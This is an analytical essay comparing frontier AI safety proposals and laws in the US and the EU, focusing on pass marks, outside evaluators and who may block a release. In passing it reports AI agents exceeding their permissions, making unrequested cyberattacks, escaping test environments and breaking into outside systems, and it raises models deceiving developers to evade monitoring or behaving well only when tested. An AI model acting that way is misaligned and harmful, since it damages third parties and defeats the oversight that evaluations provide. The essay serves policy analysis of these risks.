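While Congress was drafting its bills, three of the companies that the bills would regulate published their own plans. OpenAI released a blueprint on June 2, 2026, Anthropic followed on June 10, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, posted a proposal in July. All three want outsiders to test the most capable models, but they disagree about whether a bad result should stop a release. None of the plans sets a number that a test result must reach. A bill that Anthropic drafted later does include numbers, but they are for casualties and dollars, which no test of a model measures.

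### Who would test and who could stop a release

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the AI Risk Evaluation Act. These developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would have to publish a summary of the results and, at least every six months, a report on the risk that remains after their safeguards. They would also have to engage an outside evaluator, who would see the unredacted report, examine the most capable models and publish a review.

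In an essay described by Turan (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier models, "like airplanes", should go through technical testing, and that releases that fall short of high safety standards should not stand. Anthropic's own framework only loosely resembles aircraft certification. An aircraft maker needs a certificate before the aircraft can carry passengers, but the framework does not require the evaluator to finish before a release. The evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which may be several months old.

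Anthropic lists several options for blocking dangerous models. An agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases if the required reports were missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or got too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards. Under one optional limit, the agency could not act on its own view of the risk, so the outcome would depend on what the evaluator or the developer understood by "significant". Anthropic recognizes that companies may shop for lenient evaluators, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

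OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would assess each model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by Congress, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier models that have not had a recognized evaluation, but a model could meet this requirement even if it performed very badly.

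By September OpenAI was asking for more. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026), the requests include "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment", which would test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A gate implies that a model that fails the test could be kept from deployment, so OpenAI seems to have moved beyond its June position. The article doesn't specify who would operate the gate or what result a model would need to pass.

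Hassabis proposes an AI testing body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private regulator of Wall Street that the industry funds and the government oversees. TechCentral reports that the body would test for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, and that most of its board would be independent. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the testing protocol had proved "effective and robust", frontier models "would be required to pass it" to enter the US market.

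That later stage is the closest to an ordinary exam, but the exam doesn't exist yet, and it is unclear how anyone would show that it works. One check would be to run it on models with known dangerous capabilities and count how many pass. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, described comparable international bodies that worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. He argues that voluntary compliance makes the result "only a suggestion, not a standard". His objection applies to Hassabis's first stage but would be much weaker against the second.

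Hassabis would include foreign models and open-weight models in the testing. Anyone with the weights can remove a model's guardrails, so an open-weight model would have to pass without them, while a closed model could pass because it had good filters. TechCentral notes that Hassabis does not explain how a US body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

The AI critic Gary Marcus, who has called for such tests since 2023, welcomed the plan in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*. A reader warned in a comment under the post that if the protocol is published in advance, developers could train their models to recognize the test and behave well during it, as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to do in emissions tests.

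### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or badly injuring over 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

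An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the June framework, but the bill is narrower because it lets the government block a model only if the risk is imminent. Under the June framework, a "significant risk" was enough for the agency to act, and Anthropic mentioned imminent risk only as a reason for faster, provisional measures. If an evaluator found that a model could guide a beginner through a two-year project to make a pathogen, most people would call the risk significant, but a judge might not call it imminent.

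Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that, under the bill, Commerce could not shut down a model on its own and no other federal agency could suspend one. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these limits after its 19 days without Fable 5, though they would protect its competitors too. Press accounts don't make clear whether a licence requirement like the one in June would count as a suspension. If it didn't, officials could still use export controls to the same effect.

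Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. That bill uses the same casualty and damage figures but would let the commerce secretary issue an order without asking a judge first. Anthropic may have resisted such a power before. Newsquawk, summarizing a July Punchbowl report, attributes a delay in the Senate talks to disagreements with Anthropic and describes the dispute as between mandatory disclosure and continuing injunction powers for Commerce. This account is second-hand, and the positions may have changed since.

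The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June Anthropic opposed overriding state law unless the federal regime at least matched the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. The draft arguably doesn't meet that condition, because it requires imminent risk. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill is an early, private draft, so the wording may change.

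| Proposal | Who tests | What counts as failing | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | The developer and an outside evaluator | "Significant risk of catastrophic harm" | An agency, perhaps only through a court |
| Anthropic, draft bill | Registered outside evaluators | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge |
| OpenAI, June | CAISI | Nothing | Only the developer |
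| OpenAI, September | Not clear | Failing an alignment evaluation with no stated pass mark | Not clear |
| Hassabis, first stage | An industry-funded body | Nothing | Only the developer |
| Hassabis, later stage | The same body | Failing a protocol that does not exist yet | Not clear |

### From a test result to fifty casualties

The threshold in Anthropic's draft is precise about harm, since investigators could count the casualties after a disaster and determine whether there were more than 50. But before a release, an evaluator has only test results, and the draft as reported gives no method for using them to estimate the probability of such a disaster.

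In a hypothetical test, a model's guardrails let through one dangerous biology request in 1,000. The evaluator would need at least four more numbers to estimate the yearly risk of an attack that crosses the threshold.

| Number needed | Invented value | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People per year who seriously try to use the model to make a biological weapon | 20 | Intelligence reports and the developer's logs, both incomplete |
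| Requests each of them makes | 500 | Logs of the users the developer has caught |
| Chance of making a weapon, without and with the model's help | 0.1 percent and 1 percent | Trials in which beginners work on a harmless substitute |
| Chance that the weapon kills or seriously injures more than 50 people | 30 percent | Past attacks, of which there are few |

If the requests are independent, a person who makes 500 of them has about a 39 percent chance of getting at least one dangerous answer (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). About eight of the 20 people therefore get help. The help raises each one's chance of making a weapon by 0.9 percentage points, and 30 percent of the weapons cross the threshold. The risk is therefore roughly 2 percent a year (20 × 0.39 × 0.009 × 0.3 ≈ 0.021). This assumes that one dangerous answer is enough, which favors the attackers.

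The estimate is very sensitive to the guesses. With two attackers a year instead of 20, and a tenth of the benefit from the model's help, the risk falls to about 0.02 percent. With 200 attackers and ten times the benefit, it rises to almost 90 percent, even though the test result is the same in every case. Running more trials would measure the guardrail's failure rate more accurately, but it wouldn't make the other numbers any less uncertain. In court, the government's expert could honestly argue for the high figure and the developer's for the low one.

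Even if both experts agreed on 2 percent a year, the judge would still have to decide whether that risk was imminent. The risk over the next month would be less than 0.2 percent. A judge who took "imminent" to mean "likely within weeks" would leave the model on the market, while one who took it to mean "possible at any time" might suspend every model capable of helping.

An agency could avoid much of this by settling the assumptions before any model comes up for review. If it adopted the values in the table and set the highest tolerable risk at 0.1 percent a year, the guardrails could let through at most about one dangerous request in 27,000. About 80,000 independent trials without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that they met this limit. The developer would know what it had to achieve, and critics could challenge the assumptions in public. Defending each step in such a calculation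 is part of making a safety case, which OpenAI has also proposed.

### Definitions and assessors that do not exist yet

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision critique of OpenAI's blueprint from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, argues that most of what the blueprint relies on has yet to be built. The term "severe risk" affects what companies must evaluate, which whistleblowers get protection and when companies are liable, but OpenAI never defines it. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Khan points out that a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

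There are also too few qualified assessors. OpenAI would have CAISI certify private assessors, which makes sense when an agency has more assessments than it can handle. Khan suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers, the government could do the work itself, sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest. That seems right for now, though Khan concedes that the workload may grow as developers release more versions.

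OpenAI's deadline rule makes CAISI's capacity even more important. If developers released ten models in a year and the agency could evaluate only four, the other six would go through unevaluated. Khan would rather give an overloaded agency a limited extension, which, like OpenAI's rule, would protect developers from indefinite delay.

The blueprint takes some of these problems into account. OpenAI wants CAISI to take on new duties gradually, and would override state laws once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Khan worries that Congress could easily write the override now, while the test methods might take years, leaving a period with neither state rules nor working federal ones. Congress could prevent this by delaying the override until CAISI had published its methods and begun evaluating models.

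Anthropic acknowledges that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", but its framework would give developers only six months after enactment to start engaging evaluators. Anthropic suggests public or pooled funding to keep evaluators independent. Its draft bill lets developers pay evaluators directly if the payment does not depend on the result, though an evaluator hoping for another contract would still have a reason to be lenient.

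### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics accuse the companies of shaping the rules that govern them to their own advantage, which is known as regulatory capture. When Anthropic published its framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company was trying to lock in its dominance. After OpenAI called for regulation in September, NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that critics close to the White House were accusing the companies of seeking rules that would raise smaller competitors' costs. The Next Web makes the same argument about OpenAI's list, saying that large developers already do everything on it, while a smaller company would have to create a new department to comply.

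The companies reply that small firms would be exempt. OpenAI wants the rules to cover only the handful of companies building the most powerful models and to leave open models unrestricted. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a company that earns $400 million from AI and spends $900 million on AI research would be exempt however large its model. If an evaluation cost $5 million, a covered company would pay at most 1 percent of the revenue or research budget that brought it under the rules. The cost argument is therefore fairly weak against Anthropic's plan, but it is stronger against OpenAI's blueprint, which has no numerical threshold. Khan warns that the blueprint's audits and evaluations could act as a tollbooth for a start-up that reaches the frontier.

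Developers' influence over the tests is a more serious concern. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop measures of recursive self-improvement with frontier developers, partly from data the developers supply. Khan calls a neutral law that relies on industry-written benchmarks "in effect, an industry regime". Suppose a developer knows that its model fails on 0.1 percent of one set of questions and 5 percent of another. It will naturally recommend the first set, and the agency may never learn about the second. Khan accepts that agencies need the developers' expertise, but wants published methods, independent checks and a public body with the final say.

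OpenAI gave a different motive when it asked California to add rules to the state's frontier AI law, saying it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry", as Fortune (2026) reported in August. Both motives may be real, since a company can benefit from a rule that also makes its models safer. But legislators would be unwise to let that company decide what its models are tested on.

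### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers already apply their own pass marks. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things it had no permission to do.

Nothing else about the mark appears to be public. The phrase names a kind of failure but gives no rate, number of trials or list of tasks. "Reliably" might mean 99 times in 100 or 9,999 times in 10,000, and overstepping might mean editing the wrong file or attacking another company's server.

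The earlier GPT-6 Astra makes the standard harder to infer. OpenAI released that model with its safeguards on, although the model made unrequested attacks in 29.2 percent of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated runs without its cyber classifiers. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 did worse in comparable tests or OpenAI became stricter after its agents broke into outside systems over the summer.

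OpenAI's decision fits its June blueprint, which leaves the final choice to the developer. Under the blueprint, a competitor with the same test result could release its model, and CAISI could only publish its objections through the developer's disclosure. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that a model that sometimes exceeds its permissions poses an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That would be difficult with test results alone. Hassabis's body could block the model at the later stage if its protocol covered this behaviour and set a limit on it.

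OpenAI could help whoever has to write that limit by publishing the tasks, the number of runs and the failure rate that led it to hold the model back. If it released a revised GPT-6.1, people outside the company would also need this information to tell whether the model had improved or OpenAI had lowered the pass mark.

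## State laws: from "reasonable care" to the developer's own plan

In California, a pass mark that a developer sets for itself can be legally binding. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine a company that doesn't follow its own plan. An earlier, more demanding bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent disasters, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws similar to California's current one.

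### The duty of care in SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), which was vetoed, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to "take reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model" that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A separate clause would have banned the release of a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable such a harm.

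The bill set no failure rate or probability at which a risk became unreasonable. If California's attorney general had sued, a court would have decided whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The court would have had to consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. These considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could have done well on all of them and still lost.

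Courts have long applied similar standards. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, cites the state's Civil Code, which makes people liable for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care". In a well-known 1947 opinion, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that omitting a precaution is careless if the burden of taking it is less than the harm it guards against multiplied by the probability of that harm.

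Suppose a stricter classifier would cost a developer $5 million a year in lost business and cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. The classifier would reduce expected damage by $8 million a year, more than it cost, so a developer that left it out would have been careless. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's test, this one would not excuse a developer that skipped a cheap safeguard, but the court would still have to estimate both probabilities.

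Comparing the developer with its rivals would have been easier. If four out of five companies hired outside specialists to attack their models, the fifth would have needed to explain why it didn't. But a whole industry can be careless. In a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, which would have warned them of the weather, even though most other owners didn't carry them either. Because SB 1047 didn't treat the comparison with rivals as conclusive, a court could likewise have held an AI developer liable even if most of its rivals were no more careful.

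### Whether a developer could have shown compliance

Critics of SB 1047 complained that no developer could show it had complied, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose model won't contribute to a disaster. Supporters replied that negligence law always works this way. Surgeons, for example, operate even though no statute specifies exactly how much care is enough.

The critics overstated their case, since the bill required reasonable care, not proof of safety. A developer that tested thoroughly, kept good records and did at least as well as its rivals would have had a strong defence. But the supporters' reply doesn't fully address the ban on releases. Negligence cases usually begin after an injury, when the court knows what went wrong and can ask whether a precaution would have prevented it. Under the ban, a court might have had to judge a risk before any harm had occurred, with the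 same guesswork that Anthropic's draft bill would require.

Surgeons also have decades of court rulings and established practice to guide them. Frontier developers had very little of either in 2024, and the first ruling on what reasonable care meant for them might have come only after a catastrophe.

Other parts of SB 1047 were much easier to test. The developer's protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. Developers also had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The bill therefore combined a precise plan, written by the developer, with a vague legal duty that determined how good the plan had to be.

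In his veto statement, Newsom called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. He convened a group of experts, whose report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

### SB 53 and the developer's own words

Wiener's next bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), became law in September 2025. A developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and has over $500 million in yearly revenue must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a "frontier AI framework". The law has no general duty of reasonable care and no ban on releasing a dangerous model.

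The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company applies as a result, and its use of outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophic risk by the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act, but the company sets its own capability thresholds. By the day it releases a new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

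The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to publish the framework, making a misleading statement about it or not following it. An inspector can often use company records to check whether a developer did what it promised, but how much this reveals depends on the promise. The examples below are invented.

| Promise in the framework | What the attorney general could check | What would remain open |
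|---|---|---|
| "Ten outside specialists will each attack the biology guardrails for 200 hours before release." | Contracts, timesheets and test logs | Whether ten specialists are enough |
| "We will not release a model that fails on more than 1 in 1,000 requests in our biology test." | The number of trials and failures | Whether the test resembles real attacks |
| "We will apply safeguards proportionate to the risk." | Very little | Almost everything |

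SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague promises like the last one, because it is hard to prove that a company has broken them. SB 1047 would have prevented this by requiring objective and detailed protocols, but SB 53 has no equivalent requirement. Its ban on misleading statements helps a little. A company could violate the ban by calling its safeguards highly effective after they had failed half of its tests, though the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

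A developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. A company about to miss its own pass mark could therefore lower the mark, release the model and explain the change several weeks later. The attorney general might argue that the company had broken its published framework, but the company would reply that it had complied with the one in effect when it released the model.

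The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer that just meets the revenue threshold. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the training compute cost for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost over $100 million to train, the maximum would have been more than $10 million.

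Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement that developers hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it from the final text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. A developer only has to disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, and it may lawfully use none.

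### The first year of SB 53

In February 2026 Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But in February the office still had no official reporting system and was listing contact details on its website in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

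The most detailed guide to carrying out the law, *Trust but Verify* (2026), came out in November. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards while the state learns from what they disclose.

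By this standard, even a weak framework has some value because it shows the state what a company considers acceptable. The Carnegie report says that California must still decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It also advises the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in these decisions, including Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services.

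The state may be getting too little information because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most kinds of incident count only if somebody dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. If an AI agent broke into another company's database without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it.

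Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) refers to dozens of recent break-ins of this kind, in which models escaped from test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. A reporting law that misses most of these incidents would be a poor way to collect evidence.

The public has even less information than the state. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will not begin publishing anonymized summaries until January 2027. As of early December 2026, the attorney general does not appear to have brought any public enforcement action under SB 53. This could mean that developers have kept their promises or that the promises are too vague to violate.

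### New York, Illinois and the new auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and also relies on the developer's own published framework. The Future of Privacy Forum lists some stricter terms, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident and a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The original bill required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after what CSIS calls fierce opposition.

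The RAISE Act also lets New York write further rules. An earlier version of SB 53 would have given California's attorney general similar power, but legislators replaced it with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. New York may therefore be able to require more precise frameworks without passing another law, while California would probably need one.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, but the state has no licensing system for the auditors. In California, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, regulate who may audit AI systems but don't require any developer to have an audit.

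Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two tiers of auditor, one mandatory and one voluntary. From January 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had major responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. Auditors can also apply for the higher, voluntary status of independent verification organization. Newsom has since ordered agencies to move some of the deadlines up by about a year, and his order raises the possibility of placing these verifiers inside frontier AI companies.

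Developers might choose to have an audit anyway because, under one of the laws, an audit can reduce their liability for harm. A lenient audit would then be worth money to the company paying for it, so the rules on auditor independence matter.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Is an outside audit compulsory? | Who judges whether the plan is good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed | Yes, yearly | A court |
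| SB 53, California | In force | No | The developer |
| RAISE Act, New York | In force from January 2027 | No | The developer, unless the state adds rules |
| SB 315, Illinois | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Yes, yearly | Unclear |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Enacted, with registration from 2029 | No | Depends on the law the audit covers |

### What an auditor would check against

In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." Under these laws, a company still writes most of the criteria it is assessed against, though an outside auditor may do the assessment.

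An accountant who audits a company's books uses two sets of standards, neither written by the company. Auditing standards cover how to gather evidence, such as how many invoices to sample. Accounting standards define what the books should look like, such as when a sale counts as revenue. The "generally accepted auditing standards" in the Illinois law at best cover how to gather evidence. Nobody has written the equivalent of accounting standards for AI safety, so the auditor has to use the statute's list of topics and the company's own framework.

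Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have ten specialists attack the guardrails before each release, and all ten fail to break them. The auditor can confirm that the specialists were qualified, worked the promised hours and reported their results honestly. The developer has kept its promise, so it gets a clean report. But ten failures are still compatible with about a quarter of similar specialists succeeding, and the auditor has no standard for judging whether that rate is acceptable.

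A clean report would still be useful because it would rule out invented results and tests that never took place, which outsiders cannot do from a published summary. But customers, judges or legislators might mistake a finding that the company followed its plan for a finding that the model is safe.

### The case for leashes

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum argue for relying on companies' own plans. They use "guardrails" to mean fixed legal rules for companies, including bans, design requirements and mandatory performance levels, rather than the safeguards on a model. A law that set a maximum failure rate would be a guardrail in this sense. They prefer "leashes", which are management-based rules that give companies flexibility but require constant human oversight.

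Like Wang and colleagues, they argue that AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for one set of fixed rules. A regulator can write a single test for car brakes, including brakes that use AI, because all brakes do the same job, but a general-purpose model does many different jobs.

Fixed rules can also fail to prevent the harm they target. If a law forbids developers to use race as a variable, a model can still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, which often correlate with race. Coglianese and Crum add that companies may treat compliance with a fixed rule as permission to stop paying attention.

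The argument about variety is weaker against a test for a single hazard, such as help with nerve agents. The argument about change applies to a company's plan as well as to a pass mark in a statute, since either may be out of date in a year and SB 53 requires companies to review their plans only once a year.

The more serious objection is that a company can set itself an easy plan. Suppose two developers' biology guardrails each fail on 5 percent of test requests. One developer's framework forbids release above a 1 percent failure rate, and the other's forbids it above 10 percent. If both release their models, only the developer with the stricter plan has broken the law, and its lawyers will probably advise it to set a looser limit in its next framework.

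Some pressures push developers toward stricter plans. Frameworks are public, so journalists, customers and rivals can compare them, and a company with a conspicuously lax plan may lose business. SB 53 also leaves ordinary negligence law in place, so after a disaster the victims could use a weak plan as evidence of carelessness. But by then the guardrails would have failed, and the damage might exceed what the company could pay.

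Coglianese and Crum say that a leash works only if somebody holds it firmly. In their account, the people who must stay vigilant are mainly the company's own managers and engineers. As an example of how this can go wrong, they cite a self-driving car that hit and killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 while the human supervisor, who was supposed to take over if the system failed, was allegedly watching television on her phone. An outside auditor can provide a second check, but somebody also has to decide how much freedom the leash allows.

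### Limits on how easy a plan can be

Legislators could bring back a standard for the plan itself. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would require a plan that, "if successfully implemented", would "prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk". The bill would also forbid releases that pose such a risk. The standard would rule out an empty plan, but courts would have to decide what "unreasonable" means, as they would have under SB 1047.

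On November 18, 2026, Newsom released recommendations under which California, rather than the companies themselves, would write baseline standards for all AI companies. Random Lengths News reports that the companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The shutdown power revives an idea from SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to switch off their models. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will have to decide what the standards require.

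A more modest reform would let companies keep choosing their own pass marks but require them to state those marks in a common form. Every framework would have to include all five elements of a testable requirement, from the hazard to the scoring. A company could still accept a failure rate of 1 in 50, but it would have to publish that number, and readers could compare it with a rival's 1 in 1,000. Auditors would have definite limits to check, and after a few years the state would know which limits developers can meet. New York could try this first if its rulemaking power turns out to be broad enough.

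## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union, like California, lets the largest AI developers write their own safety frameworks, but it gives officials more power to check them. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to test a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The developer still mostly decides what result the model has to achieve.

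### From the law to a test

The EU AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law firm Steptoe explains that these are models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others.

Article 55, headed *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires providers (the companies that put the models on the market) to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also attack their own models in tests, document the results, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The article specifies no protocol, failure rate or confidence level. A provider whose careful tests showed that its guardrails fail half the time would have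 met the duty to evaluate. It is unclear whether that provider would also have met the duty to mitigate, because the article does not specify how much mitigation is enough.

A provider can show compliance by following an approved code of practice or a harmonised standard. Otherwise, Article 55(2) requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

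No such standard exists for general-purpose models, so most providers rely on the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which came out in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its Safety and Security chapter as independent experts appointed by the Commission. Following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a company could meet every commitment in it and still breach Article 55.

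Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

| Step | Key wording | What becomes more exact | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | "reflecting the state of the art" | Providers must test, attack and document | Methods and results |
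| Code, on evaluations | "high scientific and technical rigour" | Access, qualifications and time for testers | Number of trials, confidence |
| Code, on acceptable risk | tiers that "are measurable" | Every major risk needs a measurable limit | Where the limit lies |
| Provider's framework | Whatever the provider writes | Possibly a number | Whether the number is strict enough |
| Harmonised standard | None yet | Nothing so far | Everything |

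### What signatories have to do

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in an online copy from the Future of Life Institute, sets out ten commitments. A signatory first identifies its model's systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as risks to democratic processes. For each risk, the signatory describes how the harm might happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or just a word such as "moderate".

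The signatory then defines risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The signatory also describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and explains how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But the Code contains no tiers of its own. METR (2025) provides a template framework, based mainly on the Code, with example language and placeholder sections for the company to complete.

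A signatory may release a model only if it has found the risks acceptable under its own criteria. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The criteria must include a safety margin in case the model improves after the test, testers missed some of its abilities, or users get past the safeguards. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size. (Anthropic used "safety margin" differently, to mean the probably harmless requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked on purpose.)

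The Code sets more detailed requirements for evaluations. Results must be accurate within the test, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible by others. The Code suggests ways to show this, such as using large enough samples and keeping test questions out of the training data. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers the signatory is worried about. They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For most risks, they should also have at least 20 business days to test, about a week longer than Senator Warner's bill would guarantee the NSA.

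Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. Under one, a signatory can go without them if it searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick capability benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The signatory also must not know of any other change that would make the new model materially more dangerous. This exception spares companies from repeating months of work after a small update.

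The choice of reference model is a weak point. A model that was on the market before the Code came out can qualify without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as the signatory has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code also doesn't clearly prevent a model that used the exemption from becoming the reference for the next one. After ten updates that each raised the score by 2 percent, a model would score about 22 percent higher than the original. The Commission could prevent this drift by insisting on a comparison with the last model that outside evaluators tested.

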